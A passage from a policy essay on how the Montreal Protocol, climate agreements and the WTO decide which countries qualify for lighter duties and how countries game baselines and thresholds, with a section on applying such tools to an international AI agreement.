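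The budget for 2024–2026 rose to a record 965 million dollars, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports. This was close to the 975 million to 1.02 billion that the treaty's experts had estimated. In November 2026 the parties agreed on only 695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Of this, 360 million is new money, less than in any period on EIA's list even before adjusting for inflation. The other 335 million is left over from earlier budgets, so a lack of funds can't have been the only thing that held projects back.

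The experts had estimated that 1.23 to 1.69 billion dollars would be needed for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that. The Secretariat calls the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short.

### When the money falls short

A shortfall also has legal consequences, because a country can respond with a notification under paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article 5, which puts non-compliance proceedings on hold.

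Suppose a government plans to convert forty factories before the first HFC cut in 2029, but the Fund pays for only fifteen. The government sends a notification in February 2029, and the parties meet in November. For those nine months, nobody can start proceedings against it over the missed cut. It must show that it took "all practicable steps", so its case is weak if it left its own share of the work undone. The parties might then find more money, extend the suspension or decide that the Fund's help was adequate.

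These decisions follow the Fund's voting rule. Donors cannot declare their own aid sufficient if most Article 5 parties disagree, and recipients cannot excuse themselves. If neither side wins the vote, the suspension probably lapses, because extending it also requires a decision.

The protection is narrow because the limit continues to apply and the proceedings that a notification suspends usually lead only to new dates and technical help. The 1990 text also required the parties to review by 1995 whether the help had arrived, and allowed them to revise the developing countries' timetable in response.

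### The cost of staying outside

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, unless they had objected to the list. The treaty also called for the parties to consider whether they could ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the parties concluded that this was not feasible, presumably because customs officers could not tell how a circuit board had been cleaned.

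The article also discourages exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, but exempts equipment that helps to replace or destroy them. A non-party can keep trading if the parties find that it fully complies with the controls and has reported its data. This makes the ban easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer, because it depends on a country's conduct as well as its membership. A country that joined the original treaty but not a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that the amendment added, so each amendment that adds chemicals brings new pressure to join it.

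These rules change the test for joining set out earlier, B + H > C, by raising B, the gain from being inside. Suppose a country earns 50 million dollars a year from exporting refrigerators, and complying would cost it 20 million a year after any grants. If a share s of its export market lies in countries that belong to the treaty, staying out costs it 50s million a year. Joining pays once

50s > 20, or s > 0.4

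Each country that joins raises s for the exporters still outside, so early members make others more likely to join. By 1990 the treaty already included most of the big markets.

The threat was greater for countries without CFC factories, which risked losing their supply, and for exporters, which risked losing their customers. It was much smaller for a large country that made its own CFCs and sold most of its refrigerators at home. India was close to this position, since two-thirds of its users of the chemicals were in small or informal businesses. China had more exports at stake, but Pfluger finds that its domestic industries, such as foam, had little reason to change until the Fund paid them.

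### Why almost every country joined

The Protocol now has 198 parties, and different people credit the trade rules, the money or the falling cost of substitutes. The effects of the trade rules and the money are hard to separate because the import ban took effect only six months before the parties created the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists 17 accessions in the year after London, when governments could see both the grants and the coming export ban.

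The best evidence that the trade rules worked is that many developing countries joined before there was a Fund. More than twenty attended the London meeting as parties, including Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria and Malaysia. They had accepted the treaty when it combined a delay with a threat to trade and included only vague promises of aid, though some may have expected better terms to follow. The grace period and the trade threat together were evidently enough for many countries.

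It was not enough for China and India, and there is strong evidence that money mattered to them. Both openly asked for it, and both agreed to recommend the treaty when they got it. Pfluger concludes that payments and technology mattered most, with trade sanctions in support, especially for India. He relies on other scholars' accounts, not the two governments' internal records, so we should not put much weight on the exact ranking.

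The Kigali Amendment suggests that an established fund can bring in most countries well before any trade ban takes effect. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica, even though its ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not start until 2033. This evidence is only partial, because governments already know the ban is coming and developing countries have to commit themselves to the amendment to receive most of the Fund's money for HFCs.

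Cheap substitutes explain why the bargain was affordable better than they explain why China and India joined, because in 1990 the new chemicals were still expensive and largely controlled by foreign companies. Some users could do without CFCs at little cost or even save money, for instance by changing the gas in spray cans. If every conversion had cost ten times as much, donors would probably have refused to pay, and countries outside the agreement might have chosen to lose the trade rather than join. Most likely, low costs made the agreement possible, trade rules brought in many smaller economies, and funding persuaded China and India to join.

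### What the same instruments would need in AI

A fund for AI compliance would need to cover costs that outsiders can measure, such as the salaries and invoices of a licensing office, a testing laboratory or secure storage for a model. The Multilateral Fund already pays for government ozone offices, and that kind of support, together with other standing activities, made up about an eighth of the funding estimate for 2024–2026. Administration might account for most of the compliance costs in a country with no large developers.

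The cost of not training a model is much harder to establish. A refrigerator factory still sells refrigerators after it gives up CFCs, so an accountant can compare the two production lines. A developer that gives up a training run may have no equivalent product, and its loss depends on what the unbuilt model would have earned. A government could announce an ambitious project just to be paid for cancelling it. The Fund's cut-off date would do little to prevent this, because a planned project has no installation date to check.

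Trade restrictions would need a good that outsiders want, that members largely control and that somebody can monitor. Advanced chips fit fairly well because they are physical objects made by a small number of companies, but the rule would have to cover chips that foreign customers rent remotely. Access to models fits less well because a company can block customers in a given country but cannot recall a model it has already released for public download.

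To encourage countries to join an AI agreement, a trade restriction would also have to end when they joined. Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, a country that accepted the controls could trade in the chemicals again. The United States limits chip exports to China to hold back a rival, and those limits would give China a reason to join an AI agreement only if Washington agreed to lift them in return. Proposals to share AI's benefits would make the reward for joining more explicit, but they face the same reluctance to strengthen a competitor.

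China can also make its own chips and models, much as it had its own CFC factories in 1990, so a trade threat would put the most pressure on countries that only import them. Payments are unlikely to make up for the weaker pressure on China. Over three decades, the Fund has paid Chinese enterprises about as much as it may cost to train a single leading model by 2027.

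## Other ways of deciding which countries qualify

The Montreal Protocol combined a list of developing countries with a consumption test. Other agreements have relied on a list alone, on a country's own declaration of its status, or on income statistics. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target. These methods differ in who decides, what evidence counts, and how a country stops qualifying for lighter duties.

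### The climate lists

The UN climate convention of 1992 names the countries with heavier duties in two annexes. Annex I originally listed the members of the OECD at the time, the European Community, Russia and several other former communist states, all of which agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. Annex II was the same list without the former communist states, and the countries on it must also give developing countries financial help. All other parties have only general duties, such as reporting their emissions. The convention contains no test of wealth or emissions for deciding which countries belong in each annex.

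The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for Annex I parties. It required the European Union to keep its emissions 8 per cent below the 1990 level on average from 2008 to 2012, and set cuts of 7 per cent for the United States and 6 per cent for Japan.

The lists went out of date quickly. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but both stayed outside Annex I. Singapore and Qatar also stayed outside it while becoming two of the richest countries in the world. China produced about a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990, overtook the United States around 2006 and now produces almost a third. The 1990 base year also became outdated. Russia's Kyoto target was its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen by about a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so it did not need to make any cuts and had spare allowances to sell.

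The negotiators had foreseen some of this and required the parties to review both annexes by the end of 1998. But any change needed "the approval of the Party concerned", so a country that benefited from its classification could keep it. Malta and Cyprus did ask to enter Annex I after joining the EU, much as they had given up Article 5 status. Turkey, which started on both annexes, persuaded the other parties in 2001 to remove it from Annex II.

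The US Senate had already objected to China's exemption in July 1997, when it passed *S. Res. 98*, the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The resolution counts 129 developing countries, naming China first, and calls their exemption "environmentally flawed" because their emissions were growing fast and might pass those of the OECD countries by 2015.

The resolution required only that developing countries' "new specific scheduled commitments" fall within the same compliance period as the American ones, not that the two be equal. A loose cap on the growth of China's emissions from 2008 would have met that condition, but a ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would not have, because the rich countries' first period would have ended before China's duties began.

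It is hard to say how much the exemption mattered by itself. The resolution did not bind the president, and it also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, whatever other countries did. A newspaper article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Volume 143, Number 107* (1997), presents the resolution mainly as a defence against economic harm. When George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, he wrote that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the economy. Yet in 1988 the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, even though China and India were eligible for its ten-year delay. Senators could evidently accept lighter terms that had an end date, at least in a treaty that cost the United States little.

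### Self-declared status at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no list of developing countries and no test for them. According to the WTO, members announce for themselves whether they are developed or developing, although others can challenge a member's use of a particular provision. The lighter terms available to developing members are called special and differential treatment, and they include longer deadlines, technical help and looser limits. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) counts 157 such provisions and cites a British estimate that more than three-quarters of the members can use them.

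One of these provisions lets developed members spend up to 5 per cent of the value of production on certain farm subsidies and developing members up to 10 per cent, according to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*. China's limit is 8.5 per cent because existing members bargained over its terms when it joined in 2001. Self-declaration therefore gets newcomers less, because they need other members' agreement to join.

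A WTO member loses developing-country status only by choosing to give it up, and few have a reason to. The United States complains that this has stopped the WTO from distinguishing between economies that have diverged widely. Its *Self-Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance* (2019) notes that the number of extremely poor people in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 327 million to 413 million between 1993 and 2015, while other developing members became export powers. If the export powers claim the same flexibility as the poorest members, other members will offer little in negotiations, and the poorest will get no advantage over their richer competitors.

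The United States proposed four tests in 2019, any one of which would end a member's access to lighter terms in current and future negotiations:

- membership of the OECD, or an application to join it
- membership of the G20, a group of large economies
- a World Bank classification as a high-income country
- at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods

The G20 and trade tests measure a country's weight in the world economy, which matters for China and India because both rank much higher in economic size than in income per person. The OECD test is easier to avoid, since a government can delay applying to join.

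China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied that self-declaration was the most suitable method for the WTO. They wrote that existing provisions came from "negotiations and compromises and were not gifts" (quoted in Raja 2019, *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries*). This is a good argument about existing agreements, because reclassifying a country would take back something it had bargained for, but the argument is weaker for a new agreement, where no bargain exists yet.

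Within a year, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica had promised not to use the lighter terms in current and future negotiations, though all four kept their developing-country status. Brazil probably expected something in return, because it made its promise while seeking American support for its bid to join the OECD.

### What China gave up in 2025

On 23 September 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, announced in New York that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China kept its developing-country status, contrary to some headlines. Li Yihong, a senior Chinese delegate to the WTO, said the next day that the status had not changed at the WTO or anywhere else, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). PBS quotes her calling status and treatment "related but distinct".

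China also kept its rights under existing WTO agreements. Kanth (2025), in *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*, quotes a position paper that also reserves "agreed solutions with other members in current negotiations". In the talks on fishing subsidies, China offered to forgo lighter terms only if the other members addressed its "core concerns". The United States cites such conditions as a reason to doubt the pledge. China described the pledge as a political announcement, and it did not change any treaty.

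China therefore gave up a claim to lighter terms in future agreements. Several negotiators told Kanth that this might not mean much, since the WTO has few negotiations under way. China had also used the lighter terms sparingly. The WTO's agreement on customs procedures lets each developing member decide which provisions it will accept at once, which it will delay, and which require both a delay and help. China accepted 94 per cent of the provisions at once, delayed four provisions and asked for no help.

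The position paper also says that the decision sets no precedent for China's treatment as a developing country in any other organisation or treaty, so an AI negotiation would have to settle the question again. That might be easier if the text specified China's duties without addressing its status, since China, Brazil and the others have all been willing to give up some benefits but not their status as developing countries.

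The WTO itself has not replaced self-declaration. A draft reform plan at its ministerial meeting in Cameroon in March 2026 listed the benefits for developing countries among the issues to address, according to Reuters' *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026). Ravi (2026), in *India's WTO moment is now*, argues that India and other emerging economies should voluntarily give up some of these benefits. He considers a separate class for emerging economies politically sensitive because it could divide developing countries and weaken their bargaining power.

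### The test for least developed countries

The WTO does use an outside standard for its poorest members, the UN list of least developed countries. The first list, in 1971, had 25 countries. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2024 Country Snapshots* (2024) covers 45, and UNCTAD's *Classifications Newsletter* (2025) records that São Tomé and Príncipe left the list, leaving 44 countries at the end of 2024.

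The committee, a group of independent experts, reviews the list every three years using three measures. The first is gross national income (GNI) per person. The second, a human assets index, combines six indicators of health and education, such as child mortality. The third, an economic and environmental vulnerability index, combines eight indicators of exposure to shocks, including dependence on farming and unstable export earnings. The thresholds from the 2024 review apply until the next review in 2027.

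| Measure | To enter the class | To leave the class |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |

To enter, a country must meet all three conditions, agree to join, and have no more than 75 million people. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe all qualified at some point and declined. To leave, a country must pass the exit threshold on any two of the three measures. It can also leave on income alone if it passes a higher threshold, now $3,918, which is three times the ordinary one.

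The gap between the entry and exit thresholds prevents countries from repeatedly moving in and out of the category. Suppose a country enters with an income of $1,050 per person and a good harvest raises that to $1,150. If $1,088 were the threshold for both, the country would meet the income test for leaving that year and the income test for entering again after the next drought. Under the actual rules, its income counts towards leaving only once it reaches $1,306, 20 per cent above the entry threshold.

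Graduation takes years even after that. The committee must find that the country passes two reviews in a row, three years apart. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Report on the twenty-first session* (2019) explains that graduation is not automatic, so the committee then considers the country's views and an assessment of how leaving would affect it. If the committee recommends graduation, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses the recommendation and the General Assembly takes note of it. The country normally has three more years to prepare. A country that first passes in 2024 could leave in about 2030.

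In practice, graduation often takes longer. The committee recommended Vanuatu for graduation in 2012, according to The Commonwealth, but the country did not leave the list until December 2020, partly because a cyclone in 2015 led the General Assembly to postpone the date. Angola passed on income alone because of its oil. Its income was $3,207 per person in 2021, according to DevelopmentAid (2021), above the income-only line of $2,444 at the time, but its human assets index was 52, below the 66 needed to pass on that measure. The General Assembly postponed Angola's exit too, and the country was still on the list in 2024. The present rule sets the income-only line at three times the ordinary threshold, which would have been $3,666, so Angola's 2021 income would not have been enough.

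Only eight countries left the class between 1971 and 2024, but the procedure has avoided the quarrel over who belongs. The United States (2025) cites every WTO member's acceptance of objective criteria for this status as a reason to use such criteria elsewhere. But members may be accepting the result more than the method, since the class contains no major trading power and the population limit keeps any large newcomer out. A numerical test that moved China or India into a class with heavier obligations would meet far more resistance, however objective it was.

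Exempting only the countries on the UN's list of least developed countries would not exempt any leading AI company, because no developer in those countries trains frontier models. But the list leaves out Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, which may struggle just as much to staff a regulator.

### An income line for export subsidies

The WTO agreement on subsidies uses a simpler number, income per person. It bans subsidies that depend on exports, but exempts the least developed countries and a further group named in its Annex VII(b). Countries in this group keep the exemption until their income per person reaches $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three years in a row. They also keep it as long as their income per person is below $1,000 in current dollars.

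Nobody votes on the result. The WTO's secretariat takes World Bank data, does the calculation and publishes who has passed. The WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013) gives figures for 2009 to 2011, which show how the three-year rule works:

| Country | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1,023 | 1,041 | 1,066 | No |
| Sri Lanka | 989 | 1,039 | 1,153 | Yes |
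| Guyana | 1,003 | 1,013 | 928 | Yes |
| India | 871 | 926 | 966 | Yes |

Sri Lanka needed one more year above the income threshold to lose its exemption. Guyana's income fell below the threshold in 2011, which reset its count to zero, so it kept the exemption despite a brief boom. India's Department of Commerce once complained in *International Trade* that a country whose income collapsed after graduating could not regain the exemption. In 2001 WTO ministers agreed to restore it to any country on the original list whose income fell below the threshold again.

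The adjustment to 1990 dollars produces some odd results. Roughly, the calculation starts from a country's income in the 1990s and adds only real growth:

income in 2011 = income in 1999 × (1 + g₂₀₀₀) × (1 + g₂₀₀₁) × … × (1 + g₂₀₁₁)

Here g is the real growth rate of income per person in each year. The method does not account for later changes in exchange rates and export prices, even when these make a country richer in dollars. In 2011 the Republic of Congo was slightly richer than the Philippines in current dollars, with an income of $2,536 per person compared with $2,367. In constant dollars, however, Congo had $906 and remained exempt, while the Philippines had $1,126 and did not.

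A bigger dispute arose over India. By 2015 its income per person had been above the $1,000 threshold for three years, and in 2018 the United States challenged Indian export subsidies that it valued at over $7 billion a year. India argued that a country leaving the annex should have eight years to phase out its subsidies, as other developing countries had been given. A WTO panel rejected this in 2019, finding that the eight years had run from 1995 for everyone. India appealed, but the appeals body soon had too few members to hear cases, so the ruling never took effect.

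India's problem was the lack of time to adjust after its exemption ended, not the income figures or any uncertainty about when the exemption ended. The least-developed-country procedure has the opposite weakness, because it allows so much time to adjust that exits can be delayed. To provide both a clear end point and time to adjust, an agreement could use a formula to decide that a country will graduate, then give it a fixed three years from the date of that decision.

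### Targets that countries set themselves

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to submit a plan for its own emissions and does not use the climate annexes. Each party chooses the kind of target, the size of the cut and the base year, and must replace its plan every five years with a more ambitious one. Parties are legally required to submit a plan but not to meet the target in it.

The results are hard to compare. The EU promised to cut its net emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 to 2030. In 2025 China promised to bring emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, without saying how high the peak would be. India promised in 2022 that by 2030 its emissions per unit of economic output would be 45 per cent lower than in 2005. If India's economy grew by 6 per cent a year over those 25 years:

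output = 1.06²⁵ ≈ 4.3 times the 2005 level

emissions = 0.55 × 4.3 ≈ 2.4 times the 2005 level

India could therefore meet a target of 45 per cent while more than doubling its emissions. That may be fair given India's income, but no other country had to agree that it was. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century even if every country kept its promises. The agreed aim is to keep warming well below 2 °C.

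The Paris Agreement still relies partly on classification, because it requires "developed" countries to provide money, though it does not define the term. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, rich countries wanted China and the Gulf states to pay as well. The parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year, with developed countries in the lead, and only encouraged developing countries to contribute. In practice, the 1992 lists still determine who has to pay.

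The reporting rules use more limited self-selection, which might suit an AI agreement better. A developing country that cannot meet a rule can apply a looser one, but it must name the rule, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will be able to comply. Expert reviewers are not allowed to question its claim. This does little harm when the missing item is a year of emissions data. It would be much riskier for a limit on dangerous AI training, where one state's misjudgment of its own capacity could undo the other states' precautions.

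The best argument for the Paris method is that almost every country joined. The United States, however, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. When Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he complained that China could go on increasing its emissions for years. China was no longer on a list of exempt countries, but the American objection to China's lighter duties remained.

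### The methods compared

No existing method would by itself identify which countries should qualify under an AI agreement. A poverty test can find countries that need help, but a second test must exclude those that are poor on average yet powerful in the activity the agreement covers. In its 2026 paper, the United States suggests combining the two at the WTO, with general criteria for every agreement and extra ones where the main producers would otherwise escape its obligations. The same reasoning applies to AI, because few governments would accept duties that did not apply to the leading developers.

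| Method | Who decides | Evidence | How a country leaves the lighter class | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate annexes and Kyoto | The original negotiators | Mostly OECD membership in 1992 | The parties amend the list with the country's consent | Wealth and emissions changed but the lists barely did |
| WTO self-declaration | The country itself | None, though others can challenge its use | It gives up the status or some of its benefits | Large exporters can claim the same terms as poor members |
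| Least developed countries | Experts, then UN member states | Income, human assets and vulnerability | It passes two reviews, then has about three years to prepare | Exits are slow and governments can postpone them |
| WTO export subsidies | The secretariat, by formula | Income in constant 1990 dollars | Its income stays at or above $1,000 for three years | The exemption ends with no time to adjust |
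| Paris Agreement | The country itself, for its own target | Whatever the country puts in its plan | No formal class for emission targets | Ambition is uneven and hard to compare |

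## Why eligibility should rest on facts a country cannot easily change

Any test for lighter duties gives countries a reason to try to pass it. Few governments would make their people poorer to keep an exemption, but a government can quite easily let importers buy extra refrigerant in the years used to set its future limit. The argument for basing eligibility on facts a country cannot easily change is that governments are less likely to manipulate them.

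### When it pays to cross a threshold

Suppose an agreement imposes full duties on every country or company that measures more than T on some scale. One that measures x would save F by falling to T, and each unit of the fall costs it c. It moves if

c(x − T) < F

or, put another way, if x is less than T + F/c. Let the threshold be 100 units, the saving 600 million dollars and the cost of falling 20 million dollars a unit:

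F/c = 600/20 = 30 units

Any country between 100 and 130 then gains by dropping to 100. A country at 125 pays 500 million to save 600 million, while a country at 140 would have to pay 800 million for the same saving, so it stays where it is. Countries therefore cluster at the threshold and leave a gap above it, a pattern known as bunching.

Here c is the cost per unit of the cheapest way to lower the recorded figure, which may be a change in accounting. If a country can lower its figure for 1 million dollars a unit by counting differently, the range in which it pays to move stretches from 100 to 700. At 2 billion dollars a unit, the range shrinks to 0.3 units, and hardly any country is that close to the threshold. Whether a criterion is exogenous therefore depends partly on how much a country gains by qualifying. Countries that wouldn't bother to cheat on a test for a shorter form might find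 it well worth cheating for a ten-year delay.

A gradual phase-in makes the prize smaller at each point. Split the same 600 million into six steps of 100 million, which begin at 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 units. At each step

100/20 = 5 units

so a country at 124 drops to 120, but a country at 128 does not move. If countries are spread evenly along the scale, about as many of them respond as before. But none moves more than 5 units, and the total distortion is a sixth of what it was.

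A smooth phase-in can stop countries from cutting back to avoid the burden, provided it is long enough. If the burden rises evenly from zero at 100 units to 600 million at 150, each unit adds 12 million, so no country will cut a unit when doing so costs 20 million. If the same rise takes place over only 20 units, each unit adds 30 million, and countries with up to 130 units will again cut back to 100.

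This calculation leaves out whether the response does any harm. A country could change its behaviour to pass Article 5's consumption test only by using less of the listed chemicals, which was the purpose of the treaty. But a country with a higher baseline is allowed to use more later, so it gains by using more now. Within the same treaty, letting countries influence the entry test can therefore be harmless or even useful, while letting them influence their baselines is a mistake.

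### Baselines from years still to come

Negotiators gave rich countries baselines from years that were already over. The 1987 treaty based their CFC limits on 1986, and the Kigali Amendment of October 2016 based their HFC limits mainly on 2011–13. Article 5 parties got baselines from years still to come: 1995–97 for CFCs in the 1987 treaty, 2009 and 2010 for HCFCs in a September 2007 decision, and 2020–22 for HFCs in the Kigali Amendment, or 2024–26 for the later group of ten countries. This was reasonable because many developing countries used little of these chemicals but were growing fast, and baselines from past years would have held them to a low level.

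The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person also capped CFC baselines, but HCFC and HFC baselines have no such ceiling. For most Article 5 parties, the treaty text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Special situation of developing countries* amounts to this formula:

HFC baseline = average HFC use in 2020–22 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

Both parts are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. The HCFC part allows for equipment that would switch from HCFCs to HFCs.

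Now suppose a country uses one extra tonne of HFCs in 2021. Its average rises by a third of a tonne, and so does its baseline. Its later limits are percentages of that baseline, so the extra third returns every year:

2024–28: 5 years × 100% × 1/3 = 1.67 tonnes

2029–34: 6 years × 90% × 1/3 = 1.80 tonnes

2035–39: 5 years × 70% × 1/3 = 1.17 tonnes

2040–44: 5 years × 50% × 1/3 = 0.83 tonnes

total = 5.47 tonnes

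From 2045 the country may also use another fifteenth of a tonne a year, indefinitely. If a permitted tonne is worth the same in every year, and the government discounts the future at 5 per cent, the 5.47 tonnes are worth about 3.2 tonnes in 2021.

The extra tonne need not cost much either. Because the treaty counts gas when it is imported, an importer could buy a tonne in 2022 and sell it in 2023, paying only for storage and interest. Companies may have their own reason to do this if they expect the government to divide the national limit according to past sales.

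All this assumes that the country will later want more HFCs than its limit allows. If cheap substitutes become available before then, the extra permission is worthless.

It is harder to show that countries have actually inflated their baselines. *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, includes a graph of one Article 5 country's CFC use, with a clear bump just before and during 1995–97. The group did not name the country, and a single case is not much evidence. Use would probably have peaked at about that time anyway, since the freeze was due in 1999 and the Multilateral Fund was already paying for conversions. The group wanted a 2007 baseline for HCFCs so that countries would have no time to inflate it. It calculated that acting three years earlier, on its own schedule of cuts, would avoid 1.1 million tonnes of HCFCs. The parties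 chose 2009 and 2010 as the baseline years instead.

Governments can also revise their figures after the baseline years have passed. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), Mali originally reported average HFC use of about 80,000 tonnes for 2020–22 but now says it was almost 1.2 million. The revision would raise its baseline from about 400,000 tonnes to 1.49 million. Mali has an immediate reason to want the change, because it reported using 1.57 million tonnes in 2025, nearly four times its limit. Armenia and Somalia have also asked for increases.

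But Belize asked for a correction that would cut its baseline by two-thirds, because its figure for 2021 had been about ten times too high. The committee that reviews compliance recommended approving Belize's request and is still considering the other three. Poor record-keeping would explain all four requests, though it is hard to rule out anything worse from the numbers alone.

### The argument over which years to use

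A country can gain from a future baseline without inflating anything, if it gets a late enough one. During the HFC negotiations, governments proposed dates more than a decade apart. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps* lists these for Article 5 parties:

| Proposed by | Range for the baseline years | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| African and Pacific island countries, fourteen Latin American and Caribbean countries, the EU and other rich countries | 2017–19 | 2021 |
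| China and Pakistan | 2019–25 | 2025–26 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba and the English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–23 | 2025 |
| Gulf states | 2024–26 | 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–27 | 2029 |
| India | 2028–30 | 2031 |

If a country's use grows by 8 per cent a year, its average for 2028–30 is 1.08¹¹, or 2.3 times, its average for 2017–19, and every later limit would be 2.3 times as large too. India's position is therefore easy to understand. The African and Pacific countries' position is more surprising. They backed the earliest dates, which would give them the smallest limits, so evidently not all governments try to get the largest allowance they can.

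A few days before the deal, India's Centre for Science and Environment compared the two leading baseline options in *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/ 2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016). It estimated that the amendment would avoid about 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if every Article 5 party used 2020–22, and 51 billion if they all used 2024–26. The estimate was 59 billion if only China used the earlier years, because the centre put China's share of the group's HFC use at 60 per cent.

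The centre called the gap between 64 and 59 insignificant and urged rich countries to accept two baselines, which is roughly what happened. Its scenarios change the baseline and also delay the freeze and the cuts by four years, so they do not show the effect of the baseline alone. Still, they support the point that generous terms for many small users can weaken an agreement less than slightly generous terms for one very large user.

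### What China's unused allowance shows

China used 769.4 million tonnes of HFCs in 2023, or 85 per cent of the limit that took effect in 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. Even after the 10 per cent cut due in 2029, China could use 45 million tonnes more than in 2023. The agency concludes that the baseline formula leaves too much room for growth. That room appears even larger in 2024, when China used 572.3 million tonnes, 37 per cent below its baseline of 905.1 million, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

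This is good evidence that the limit is loose, but not that China inflated its use in 2020–22. The formula creates spare room by design, because it adds 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline to actual HFC use. On Mali's original figures, four-fifths of the baseline came from the HCFC part, so the country had a limit five times its reported use without inflating anything. China's use might also have fallen after 2022 because builders installed fewer air conditioners, or because factories had moved to other gases. Companies may have stocked up in 2023 and drawn on those stocks in 2024, which would make the drop between the two years look bigger than it was.

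Showing that China inflated its baseline would require an estimate of what it would have used in 2020–22 if those years had not counted. Comparing the two groups of Article 5 parties offers a rough way to do this, because China's baseline years were 2020–22 and India's are 2024–26. If use in each country rose unusually fast in its own baseline years and then fell back, inflation would be the likely reason. India reported 66.8 million tonnes for 2024, its first baseline year, but the full comparison won't be possible until the figures for 2026 and later are available.

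### Factories that produced more waste gas to earn credits

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism provides much stronger evidence. It let industrialised countries buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, with one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 warms the climate so strongly that a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned.

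How many credits it earned therefore depended on how much waste it made, and managers had some control over that. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, waste can exceed 4 per cent of HCFC-22 output, while one advanced plant got it down to 1.37 per cent. Take an invented factory that makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year:

at 1.5% waste = 20,000 × 0.015 × 11,700 = 3.51 million credits

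at 3% waste = 20,000 × 0.03 × 11,700 = 7.02 million credits

At 10 dollars a credit, the factory makes an extra 35 million dollars a year by running its process badly. Munnings and colleagues cite costs of about 13.6 million dollars to install the incinerator and 35,000 dollars a year to run it. In *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch put the profit from credits at up to five times the profit from selling the HCFC-22. In the threshold model, F was very large and c was close to zero.

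Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, tested whether factories responded to the credits. He used data from the registered projects to compare periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them nothing, and their total HCFC-22 output seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) reported that HCFC-22 output at several plants matched the creditable amount every year, although it had been lower or more variable before crediting began. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, points out that the rules contained safeguards meant to keep baselines realistic, but these evidently left managers enough freedom to adjust production. The scheme's board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010, according to Carbon Market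 Watch (2011).

The overall damage is less certain than the response. Munnings and colleagues examined twelve projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. They found that some credits represented no real reduction, but that other rules were so strict that plants destroyed gas without receiving credit for it. The two amounts nearly cancelled out, so the projects had little net effect on emissions. This estimate depends on how much gas each plant would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. It is compatible with Schneider's finding, because a factory can exploit one part of a formula while another part gives it too few credits. A designer should not count on the two errors being the same size.

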